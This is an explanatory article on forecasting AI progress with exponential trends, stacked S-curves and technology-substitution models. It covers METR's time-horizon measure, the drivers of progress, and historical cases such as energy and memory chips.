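# Regime-switching and stacked S-curve models of AI progress

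## Trends, S-curves and drivers of AI progress

Regime-switching models and stacked S-curve models are statistical models of growth that comes in phases. Forecasters who apply them to artificial intelligence treat progress as the result of successive drivers, each of which raises capabilities quickly for a time and then runs out. A stacked S-curve model gives each driver its own curve, which rises and then levels off, and adds or multiplies the curves together. A regime-switching model divides history into periods, or regimes, each with its own growth rate, and assigns probabilities to switches between them. Economists and technology researchers used both kinds of model long before anyone applied them to AI. The main alternative, which is much simpler, is to extrapolate a single exponential trend.

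### The exponential trend

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is its doubling time, D. If the quantity starts at y₀, its value after a time t is

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/D)

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

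Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward means multiplication by the same factor, an exponential is therefore a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. A lasting change in the growth rate appears on such a chart as a kink, which is much harder to spot on an ordinary axis.

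### The S-curve

Growth in the real world ends somewhere, and the usual curve for growth that ends is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w))

L is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The midpoint, m, is the date when the curve reaches half of L and rises fastest in absolute terms. The width, w, sets how long the rise takes, which is about 4.4w from 10% to 90% of L.

Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−(t − m)/w) is so large that the 1 added to it makes little difference. Without the 1, the formula becomes L · e^((t − m)/w), an exponential with a doubling time of about 0.69w. The logistic lies below this exponential by exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the midpoint. The table shows three curves that start at about 1 with the same initial doubling time.

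| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 203.8 | 71.9 |

With noisy data, nobody could tell the first two numerical columns apart until six or more doublings had passed. Early data also can't separate the ceiling from the midpoint, because early in the curve the two enter the formula only through the product L · e^(−m/w). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged, and so does raising the ceiling a thousandfold and moving the midpoint ten doubling times later. At seven months per doubling, ten doubling times shift the date of the slowdown by nearly six years. A logistic fitted to early data alone can therefore give the current level and the growth rate,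 but almost nothing about when growth will stop.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters of AI most often fit these curves to the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 at four minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model takes, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

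To measure it, METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. Skilled professionals, typically about four per task, attempted them against the clock, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits the equation

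log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task of human time t, α reflects its general ability and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). This is a logistic curve too, but it runs along task length and falls, while the S-curve of progress runs along calendar time and rises. Release dates play no part in the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. The exponential appears only when METR plots the finished horizons against the dates.

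The trend in AI time horizons has become steeper on a logarithmic chart. Kwa and colleagues at METR, who introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that it had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, released in January as Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on.

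Individual points on that chart are much less certain than its slope. A later METR note by one of the original paper's main authors puts the usual error at a factor of about two in either direction, and more for recent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reran the analysis with uncertain human times instead of exact ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

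A bend in the series can also come from how progress is measured. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AIs and compared that with the time it takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, and GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had one of around 2 hours 17 minutes. The leading models passed through that range in the years when the trend steepened, so some of the steepening may be an artefact of the measurement.

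The longest time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few tasks that the newest models fail. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned on its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the scale. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that capping task length at 8 hours would by itself lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%.

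METR has since extended the scale in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models lagged on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

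A separate dispute is whether time horizons on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from OpenAI's data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, roughly a thirtieth of the length implied by extrapolating METR's series. This figure includes Naam's own adjustments, and METR's human times come from people new to the task, who need longer than insiders. A constant gap would lower METR's trend line without changing its slope. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, which would make the doubling time for real work longer than the one on METR's chart.

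### Drivers

The common explanation for the steeper line is that a new driver, meaning a source of AI progress that can run out, took over. For years the main driver was larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and each generation of models improved as developers used more computing power and more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

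Both drivers have roughly predictable limits. Pretraining needs ever larger budgets and ever more text. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so it has brought gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America. Its early growth may also have been a one-off. A laboratory that devotes 5% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold, but once the share is 50%, it can at most double, and any further growth has to come from a larger total. A driver that starts from a small share would therefore grow fast and then slow down, following an S-curve. Some analysts have fitted METR's series with one S-curve for base models and another for reasoning.

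The drivers of AI progress are difficult to tell apart even in hindsight. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, which would be a further driver. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth of spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) credits part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier to achieve without any increase in research effort.

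### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

A curve with one term for each driver will nearly always match the record better than a straight line, but this is only weak evidence in its favour. A close match to the data used to fit the curve (in-sample fit) does not guarantee accurate predictions of other data (out-of-sample accuracy).

Adding parameters never worsens the best in-sample fit when the richer curve contains the simpler one as a special case. An exponential has two parameters, a level and a growth rate. A logistic has three, and it approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises and its midpoint moves later, so the best logistic fits past data at least as well as the best exponential. The sum of two logistics has six parameters and reduces to a single logistic if the second ceiling is zero. A polynomial of degree five passes exactly through any six points on different dates,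 fitting the noise as well as the trend, and often gives absurd values just after the last point.

METR's original equation gives each AI its own slope β, which makes 52 parameters for the 26 AIs that Nguyen and Fithian studied. Using a single shared slope reduces this to 27. The larger model must fit the in-sample data at least as well, but the smaller one did better on 11 of 12 measures on data left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight-line dependence on log human time with one flexible curve shared by all the AIs, and predictions improved again. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for every AI, which did not beat the shared slope. The added flexibility helped when the curve was estimated from all the AIs' data together. Because these models don't use dates, the tests measured how well they predict unseen results, not future progress. Testing a forecast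 of progress requires fitting the curve to data up to some date and comparing its predictions with later data.

METR says on its measurements page that it doesn't fit a logistic to the horizons because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because a fit to only the early part of the curve can give wildly different ceilings after small changes in the data. In 2025 METR also compared the exponential with a straight line on an ordinary scale and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better, but the comparison was in-sample and only covered models up to March 2025.

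Exponential growth must eventually end, but an S-curve with its bend in the wrong place can forecast the next few years worse than an exponential, and early data do not reveal where the bend is. By modelling the drivers of progress, modellers can try to estimate the bend from other evidence, such as limits on budgets, text or checkable problems. They must then also estimate when new drivers will arrive, because one driver's slowdown matters much less if another arrives in time. Some use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the next driver arrives given that it has not arrived yet, but AI has had only two or three such arrivals from which to estimate it. Since nobody can date these arrivals in advance, it is an open question whether a model that names the drivers forecasts better than a single straight line on a logarithmic scale.

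## How successive S-curves can add up to a steady exponential

A series of drivers that each level off can together produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale, just as one steady cause would. Once new drivers stop arriving, little growth remains.

### Adding the curves

Number the drivers in order of arrival and let each follow a logistic curve of the same width, w. Their midpoints lie D years apart, and each ceiling is r times the last, with r greater than 1. If driver 0 has a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, driver k has a ceiling of rᵏ and its midpoint at kD. The total at time t is

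f(t) = Σₖ rᵏ / (1 + e^(−(t − kD)/w))

where the sum runs over all drivers, past and future. Now move D years ahead. Each driver has reached the fraction of its ceiling that its predecessor had reached D years before, and its ceiling is r times as high. Every term therefore equals r times the previous driver's old term, which gives

f(t + D) = r · f(t)

A total that grows by the same factor r every D years follows an exponential trend, with a growth rate of ln(r)/D and a doubling time of D · ln(2)/ln(r). Growth can vary within each D-year period, so the total equals r^(t/D) multiplied by a function that repeats every D years.

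The sum is finite only if ln(r) is smaller than D/w. Long before its midpoint, a logistic is nearly an exponential with growth rate 1/w, so a driver far in the future contributes about rᵏ · e^((t − kD)/w) today. Each successive driver's contribution is the previous one multiplied by r · e^(−D/w). This factor must be below 1, because otherwise the contributions never shrink and their infinite sum diverges. Equivalently, 1/w must exceed the trend's growth rate, ln(r)/D, so each driver must start out growing faster than the trend it helps to sustain.

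Suppose each ceiling is 4 times the last, the midpoints are 2 years apart and the width is 0.4 years. The condition holds easily, since ln(4) is about 1.4 and D/w is 5. The total quadruples every two years, so it doubles once a year on average. Each driver takes about 1.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and early on it doubles every 3.3 months.

The curve in this example ripples only about 6% above and below the trend, too little to notice in noisy data. Halving the width to 0.2 years raises the ripple to about 25%, and doubling the width to 0.8 years shrinks it to about 0.15%. The ripple has a larger effect on the growth rate. With a width of 0.4 years, the doubling time measured over a short stretch swings between about 9½ and 16 months, although the average never changes. A steeper stretch of a chart, such as the one since 2024 in METR's series, could therefore be the fast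 part of a ripple, in which case extrapolating it would overshoot.

The step from f(t) to f(t + D) works for any rising curve, not just the logistic, provided the sum is finite. The exponential comes entirely from assuming that the ceilings grow by a constant factor at constant intervals, which the algebra does not justify. This assumption did not hold for DNA sequencing. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the decade before 2008, the cost of sequencing fell at roughly the pace of Moore's law, halving about every two years. After a new generation of machines took over, the cost of a personal genome fell from $340,000 in 2008 to $4,200 in 2015, an 81-fold drop in seven years, compared with about 11-fold at the old pace.

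### When no successor follows

Suppose driver 0 is the last. The table compares the total with and without successors, scaled so that the unbroken chain equals 100 at driver 0's midpoint.

| Years from driver 0's midpoint | Successors keep arriving | No successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 25 | 25 |
| −1 | 46 | 45 |
| 0 | 100 | 97 |
| 1 | 183 | 146 |
| 2 | 400 | 154 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 155 |

At the midpoint, the chain without a successor stands at 97 and can rise only to 155, a factor of 1.6 or about 0.7 of a doubling, while the trend keeps doubling every year indefinitely. The growth rate at that moment doesn't show the coming slowdown, because the chain is still doubling every 11 months, slightly faster than its long-run average.

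Other values of r and w change the figure but can't raise it to a full doubling. When the last driver reaches its midpoint, every earlier driver is past its own, so the total is more than half of its final level.

The two columns of the table differ by only 3% at the midpoint because the next driver has hardly begun, though it will eventually be four times as large as driver 0. The columns don't differ by a factor of two, the usual error in a single METR time horizon, until about 20 months after the midpoint. By then the chain without a successor has almost stopped growing. Many readings taken together would reveal the slowdown sooner, but only after it had started.

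### Multiplying instead of adding

In the product form, each driver multiplies capability by a factor that rises from 1 to 1 + g along a logistic curve. Counting from a first driver, k = 0, total capability relative to its starting level is

C(t) = Πₖ (1 + g / (1 + e^(−(t − kD)/w)))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, where each driver adds a step of height ln(1 + g). With one step every D years, log capability rises with an average slope of ln(1 + g)/D. Steps that are wide relative to D overlap to form a nearly straight line, while narrow ones leave visible plateaus. The product form works for steps of any width, because a driver far in the future multiplies today's total by almost exactly 1. It does need a first driver, because infinitely many completed drivers would already have multiplied capability without limit.

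The two forms are closer than they look. If each driver finishes before the next one starts, the earlier drivers in the sum have together reached rᵏ/(r − 1) when driver k begins. Once driver k has completed a fraction S of its rise, the total is

rᵏ/(r − 1) · (1 + (r − 1) · S)

which is the product form with g = r − 1. A chain of separate additions with ceilings that grow fourfold is therefore the same curve as a chain of separate fourfold multiplications. The missing successor has the same effect too. With g = 3, the last driver has multiplied capability by 2.5 at its midpoint and will end at 4, which again leaves a factor of 1.6.

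The sum and product forms behave differently when drivers overlap. In a sum, the overall growth rate is the average of the drivers' growth rates, weighted by their shares of the total, so the total can never grow faster than its fastest-growing driver. In a product, the growth rates add, so two drivers growing moderately at the same time can produce a fast trend. The forms also differ in how much an old driver still matters. In the example, suppose driver 0 has levelled off and someone then doubles the contribution of the driver before it. The sum rises by about a fifth, because the old driver is by then a small part of the total. In the product, doubling any factor doubles the total.

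To keep an additive trend going, each new driver must bring an absolute gain several times larger than the last. To keep a multiplicative trend going, each driver need only bring the same proportional gain. When the steps are separate, these requirements are identical, because a constant proportional gain on a growing base is a growing absolute gain, so continued growth is no easier in the multiplicative form even though it sounds easier.

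An experiment could distinguish additive gains from multiplicative ones, which the historical curve can't do. Researchers could give the same reasoning training to a weak base model with a 10-minute time horizon and a stronger one with a 40-minute horizon. If the training adds an hour to each, their horizons become 70 and 100 minutes. If it multiplies each by four, they become 40 and 160 minutes. Real drivers of progress may do something in between.

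### Loglets and Kurzweil's cascade

Researchers who fitted curves to populations, infrastructure and markets formalized this idea. In *Bi-logistic growth* (1994), Meyer proposed a model for systems with two phases of logistic growth, which may overlap or follow one another. Meyer, Yung and Ausubel extended it to any number of phases in a 1999 primer for their software, Loglet Lab. They called each component a loglet, a blend of "logistic" and "wavelet".

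A loglet analysis begins with a choice of how many curves to use. A fitting program then adjusts the ceiling, midpoint and duration of all the curves together until their sum lies as close to the data as possible. To inspect one component, the analyst subtracts the other fitted curves from the data and divides what remains by that component's ceiling, which gives a fraction F. If the component is logistic, then

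ln(F / (1 − F)) = (t − m)/w

so a plot of the left side against time is a straight line, and departures from it are easy to see. Epidemiologists have borrowed the method. *Bi-logistic model for disease dynamics caused by Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Russia* splits the country's cumulative tuberculosis cases into a wave centred on 1981 and a nearly five times larger one centred on 2004. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, apply the sum of logistics to computer chips, and *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) applies it to AI itself.

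In an early application, *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (1996), Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel fitted England's population from 1541 to 1975 with two logistics, one with a ceiling of 5 million and another, centred on 1892, that adds 48 million. Japan's first logistic has a ceiling of 33 million, and its second, centred on 1950, adds 103 million. The second logistic raised the limit about tenfold in England and fourfold in Japan, but at no regular interval. For the United States they used four overlapping logistics tied to long economic expansions, but conceded that other fits were equally good and that the method "does not say what will come next". They then drew a larger logistic through the midpoints of the four, which levels off at about 390 million people around 2100, and called the exercise "acrobatic". This shows that successive S-curves can add up to a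 bigger S-curve as readily as to an exponential, if each new driver adds proportionally less than the last.

A new driver can also raise the ceiling without adding growth of its own. In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) model a single growth process whose limit rises along a logistic curve as new technologies spread, and they report that this model also fits the populations of England and Japan. If the underlying growth rate stays fixed, a new driver in such a model can prolong a trend but cannot make it steeper than that rate.

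Kurzweil (2001) gives the best-known, though less formal, version of the idea in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argues that each paradigm, his word for a method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve until it exhausts its potential, and that a new paradigm then takes over, so the successive S-curves form a continuing exponential. His main case is computing, where he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines across five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The plot curved upward on a logarithmic scale. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In the terms of the derivation above, ln(r)/D was rising, so the ceilings were growing by larger factors, the paradigms were arriving faster, or both.

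Kurzweil's cascade shows one technology replacing another, but he also writes that "Independent innovations multiply each other's effect" and gives a circuit technology, a better wiring method and a faster processor design as examples.

He expects successors because each generation of technology provides better tools for building the next, but the equations he offers in support don't model paradigms. They assume that computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which gives a smooth exponential. Adding exponentially growing spending makes the growth rate itself rise. The equations include no limits, so they can't be used to predict whether a replacement will arrive in time when a paradigm reaches its limits. The historical argument is stronger, since computing had changed paradigm at least four times, but computing is a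 favourable example. A technology whose successor never came would not have left a century-long exponential to plot. Muir and colleagues similarly describe five hard drive storage technologies that together doubled density almost every year for about 25 years, and the same caution applies to that example.

AI provides less evidence, because its two or three drivers so far are too few to show whether they arrive at regular intervals. A steady trend up to now should hardly change a forecaster's estimate of whether another driver is about to take over, because the trend would look almost the same without one. In the worked example, the two histories differ by 3% at the last driver's midpoint. Forecasters need evidence other than the total, such as how often drivers have arrived before, or measurements of a candidate driver on its own while its contribution to the total is still too small to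 see.

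## Models of one technology replacing another

Substitution models track the share of a market that a new technology takes from an old one. That share can grow visibly while the new technology is still too small to change the market's total. Economists and engineers have fitted these models since the 1950s to products as different as seed corn, steel furnaces and memory chips.

### The Fisher-Pry model

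John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric published the standard model in 1971. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list its three assumptions. Many technical advances are new ways of meeting an old need, a new technology often replaces the old one completely, and the newcomer's proportional growth slows as less of the old technology remains to be replaced. If f is the new technology's share of the market, the third assumption gives

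df/dt = k · f · (1 − f)

where k is a constant. Let R = f/(1 − f) be the ratio of the new share to the old. Differentiating gives dR/dt = (df/dt)/(1 − f)², which simplifies to k · R. The ratio therefore grows exponentially from beginning to end, while the share itself follows a logistic curve:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when the two technologies have equal shares. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, R is a straight line.

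The ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's is 1/9 when the new technology has a 10% share and 9 when it has a 90% share. If the ratio grows exponentially at rate k, this 81-fold increase takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k. Going from a 1% share to 50% takes slightly longer, ln(99)/k, or about 4.6/k.

Models of one technology replacing another use the S-curve from the earlier sections with the ceiling fixed at 100%. The new technology's current share and its growth rate are therefore enough to estimate when the curve will reach its midpoint, even early on.

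The replacement of horses by cars in the United States is an example of this calculation. The census counted about 3.2 million horses off farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920, while registered cars rose from about 0.46 million to 8.1 million. The ratio of cars to horses rose 33-fold, from 0.14 to 4.8, so k is ln(33)/10, or 0.35 per year. At that rate, the ratio doubled every two years and reached 1 in the middle of 1915, and cars went from 10% to 90% of the combined total in about 12.6 years. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013) uses a longer series and also puts the crossing at around 1915.

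The Fisher-Pry model forecasts each technology's share of a market but not the market's total size, so it does not account for the near tripling in the total number of cars and horses over the same decade. The choice of competitors also matters. Mercure notes transition researcher Frank Geels's objection that electric trams and bicycles also shaped the change, though neither took over.

Fisher and Pry fitted their model to 17 substitutions, including synthetic for natural fibres and rubber, and nearly all such fits look good in hindsight. Fitting one early is harder, even with a known ceiling. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2017) studied early growth in four settings where people usually give up one thing to adopt another. A power law, with growth proportional to a fixed power of time, fitted better than an exponential or a logistic for 98.6%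 of 885 mobile handsets, 83.5% of 126 car models, 79.6% of 2,672 phone apps and 74.1% of 6,399 scientific fields. Under a power law the growth rate falls steadily from the launch, so an exponential fitted to the first months would overshoot. The data count people adopting single products or fields, not market shares of whole technologies, so they weaken the Fisher-Pry model only for the early phase.

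### Several technologies at once

Energy markets usually have more than two serious competitors, so *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) extended the model to treat wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear energy as technologies competing for one market.

In their model each source passes through growth, saturation and decline. A growing source follows its own Fisher-Pry line upward, and a declining one follows a line downward, unaffected by newcomers. Only one source saturates at a time, the oldest one whose share is still growing. It has no line of its own during this phase and receives whatever the others leave:

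fⱼ(t) = 1 − Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢ(t)

The table gives an invented example. The ratio of coal's share to the rest of the market falls by 4.6% a year, while the ratios for gas and nuclear energy grow at the same rate. Oil has the remaining share.

| Year | Coal | Oil | Gas | Nuclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 54% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 17% | 53% | 28% | 2% |
| 20 | 12% | 47% | 39% | 2% |
| 35 | 6% | 33% | 56% | 5% |

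The other three lines entirely determine oil's decline, because oil is the remainder. Its saturation ends when its curve of ln(f/(1 − f)) is closest to a straight line, defined as the point where the ratio of curvature to slope is smallest. In the example this happens after about 35 years. Oil then declines along a straight line with the slope it has reached, and gas becomes the remainder.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted about 300 cases and found mainly that the changes were slow and regular. A new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, even through wars and depressions.

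They also tested the method on data it had not seen, using only the years from 1900 to 1920 to project the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas to 1970. The projections stayed close to the actual shares, with an error of about 7 percentage points for gas in 1970. This is much better evidence than a good in-sample fit, although they already knew the outcome when they ran the test.

The model needs added assumptions when a source is new. A subsidised source usually grows fast at first and slows once it has to cover its own costs, typically at 2–3% of the market, though gas kept its early pace up to about 10%. Nuclear energy had only just passed 1%, so the authors set its future growth rate cautiously, using construction plans, and projected that it would have 6% of the world market in 2000. They wrote that the model "does not predict the introduction of a new technology", and they added a hypothetical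 source called "Solfus", for solar energy or fusion, that would start in 2000 and grow as fast as nuclear energy.

### How the energy forecasts fared

Their forecasts included a fairly rapid end to coal and a leading role for natural gas. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, added later data to Marchetti's original chart and found "an astonishing deviation".

| Source | Forecast share at the end of the century | Actual share |
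| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

Gas fell 27 points short of its forecast, the same amount by which oil and coal together exceeded theirs. The energy historian Vaclav Smil, in *Moore’s Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* (2008), puts coal’s share at about 27% in 1973 and oil’s at 48%. Assuming no change after 1973 would have missed coal by about 2 points and oil by 11, compared with 15 and 12 for the substitution model. The two sets of figures may count energy slightly differently, but the gap for coal is too large for that to change the comparison.

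Smil had already criticised the model in 2000. Devezas and colleagues report that he thought Marchetti was wrong to believe outside forces could not affect the system's dynamics. After 1973 the world moved from a regime of substitution to one of largely stable shares, for reasons that Smil said included the return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the Soviet collapse and a more efficient China. By 2008 coal's share had risen to nearly 29%, and the world was using twice as much of it as in 1973. Smil is harsher about energy forecasting in general. His *Energy at the Crossroads* (2006) lists forecasts by supporters of both nuclear power and renewables that missed by a factor of ten or more, although these were not substitution forecasts.

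Devezas and colleagues agreed that the forecast had failed but thought Marchetti had chosen the wrong competitors. They merged oil and gas into a single source and added energy efficiency as a rival to fuel. If an economy comes to produce 1.5 times as much output per unit of energy, a fuel with 45% of the market counts as 30%, and efficiency gets the other 15 percentage points. With these changes the smooth pattern returned. But to project it to 2075, they had to assume that a new source, some mix of nuclear energy and renewables, would grow at the traditional rate.

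Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, calls the original picture "unquestionably no longer valid" and dates the first deviations to the mid-1960s, more than a decade before the 1979 report. He repaired the model differently, grouping coal with oil, and gas with hydroelectricity. Using data to 2017, he forecast that renewables other than hydroelectricity would have 5.4% of the world market in 2050. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024), he separated gas from hydroelectricity and used data to 2020, which the supplier had restated in new units. His forecast for the same renewables was then 28%, a fivefold increase after three more years of data, a change of units and a new grouping. In each repair, the groups were chosen after seeing which ones made straight lines, so a good fit is weak evidence that the groups are right.

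### Competition between pairs

A more general approach borrows the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for species that compete or prey on one another. Mercure writes them for the market shares of any number of technologies as

dSᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · Sᵢ · Sⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the speed at which technology i takes share from technology j, and αⱼᵢ = −αᵢⱼ because one side's gain is the other's loss. With two technologies this is the Fisher-Pry equation. With more, every technology exchanges share with every other at the same time, and none has to be the remainder. Mercure (2012), in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, argues that the Marchetti-Nakicenovic equations hold only when the changes come as a sequence of two-way contests.

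He also explains that the speed of replacement depends on how quickly the old units wear out and how quickly the new industry can expand to supply replacements. The speed therefore depends on both technologies, so a forecaster cannot assume that a new technology will spread equally fast in every market. Energy changes slowly partly because power stations last for decades.

The equations can describe relations other than pure competition if they track absolute amounts instead of shares. Dattee and colleagues credit the innovation researchers Pistorius and Utterback with a version in which technologies compete, prey on each other or help each other grow. Coccia's *Killer Technologies* (2019) describes how sailing ships improved when steamships first threatened them. A share model would misjudge the early years of such a case because it assumes that the old technology does not improve.

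### The Norton-Bass model

Norton and Bass took a different route in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987). They wanted to model the sales of successive generations of a product, including the growth of the market that the Fisher-Pry model leaves out. They started from Bass's earlier model of how a single product spreads, in which the fraction of eventual buyers who have adopted by time t after launch is

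F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p+q)t))

The coefficient p is the rate at which people adopt without being influenced by other buyers, for example because of advertising. The coefficient q measures the influence of those who have already adopted. When q is much larger than p, the curve is close to a logistic.

With two generations, the second launched at time τ, sales are

S₁(t) = m₁ · F₁(t) · [1 − F₂(t − τ)]

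S₂(t) = F₂(t − τ) · [m₂ + m₁ · F₁(t)]

Here m₁ is the potential market for the first generation, and m₁ · F₁(t) is what it would sell at time t if it had no successor. The factor in brackets in the first equation is the fraction of those sales it keeps. F₂(t − τ) is zero until the successor launches at time τ, so the first generation loses no sales before then. In the second equation, m₂ is new demand that only the second generation can serve, and m₁ · F₁(t) is the older demand it can capture. F₂(t − τ) is the fraction of both that it has captured by time t.

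Suppose m₁ is 100 and m₂ is 150, with the first generation at 80% of its potential and the second at 50%. The first generation then sells 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 units and the second sells 0.5 × (150 + 80) = 115, for a total of 155.

Adding the two equations gives

S₁(t) + S₂(t) = m₁ · F₁(t) + m₂ · F₂(t − τ)

In total sales, the sales that move from one generation to the other cancel out. The total is therefore a sum of S-curves, as in the stacked models of the previous section, and each generation adds only the demand that it creates itself. A market can be in the middle of a complete replacement without any sign of it in total sales.

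Norton and Bass fitted the model to several generations of dynamic random access memory chips, which computers use for working memory. Each generation held four times as many bits as the last. They kept p and q the same for every generation. If p and q also stay the same for a new generation, a forecaster needs only its market size and launch date to draw its curve. They also tested the model out of sample by fitting it to part of the data and forecasting the rest, but only for chips that were already on sale.

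*A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* later pointed out that the original model doesn't distinguish between people who switch from the old generation to the new one and people who skip the old one. Dattee and colleagues argue that classical models don't capture how sales of an old product often drop suddenly when its successor takes off, as happened with memory chips and with video cassettes when DVDs arrived.

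The launch date τ is an input to the model. Sales of the first generation can't be used to predict it, because the second generation has no effect on them until it launches. One way around this is to treat the date as a decision. In *Timing diffusion and substitution of successive generations*, Mahajan and Muller derive a rule that a firm with the next generation ready should either launch it at once or wait until the old one is mature. They applied the rule to four generations of IBM mainframe computers and concluded that IBM had introduced its 360 and 370 families too late. The rule doesn't apply to the discovery of a new driver of AI progress, because a laboratory can't choose when that happens.

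### What would count as a share in AI

To apply these models to AI, a forecaster must first decide what market the drivers compete for. Computing power for training is the obvious candidate, since a laboratory cannot use the same chip for reinforcement learning and pretraining at once. Developers only occasionally disclose how they divide it. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, cost about $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for training V3. The reasoning stage was therefore about 5% of the combined cost. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, which suggests a share near 50%.

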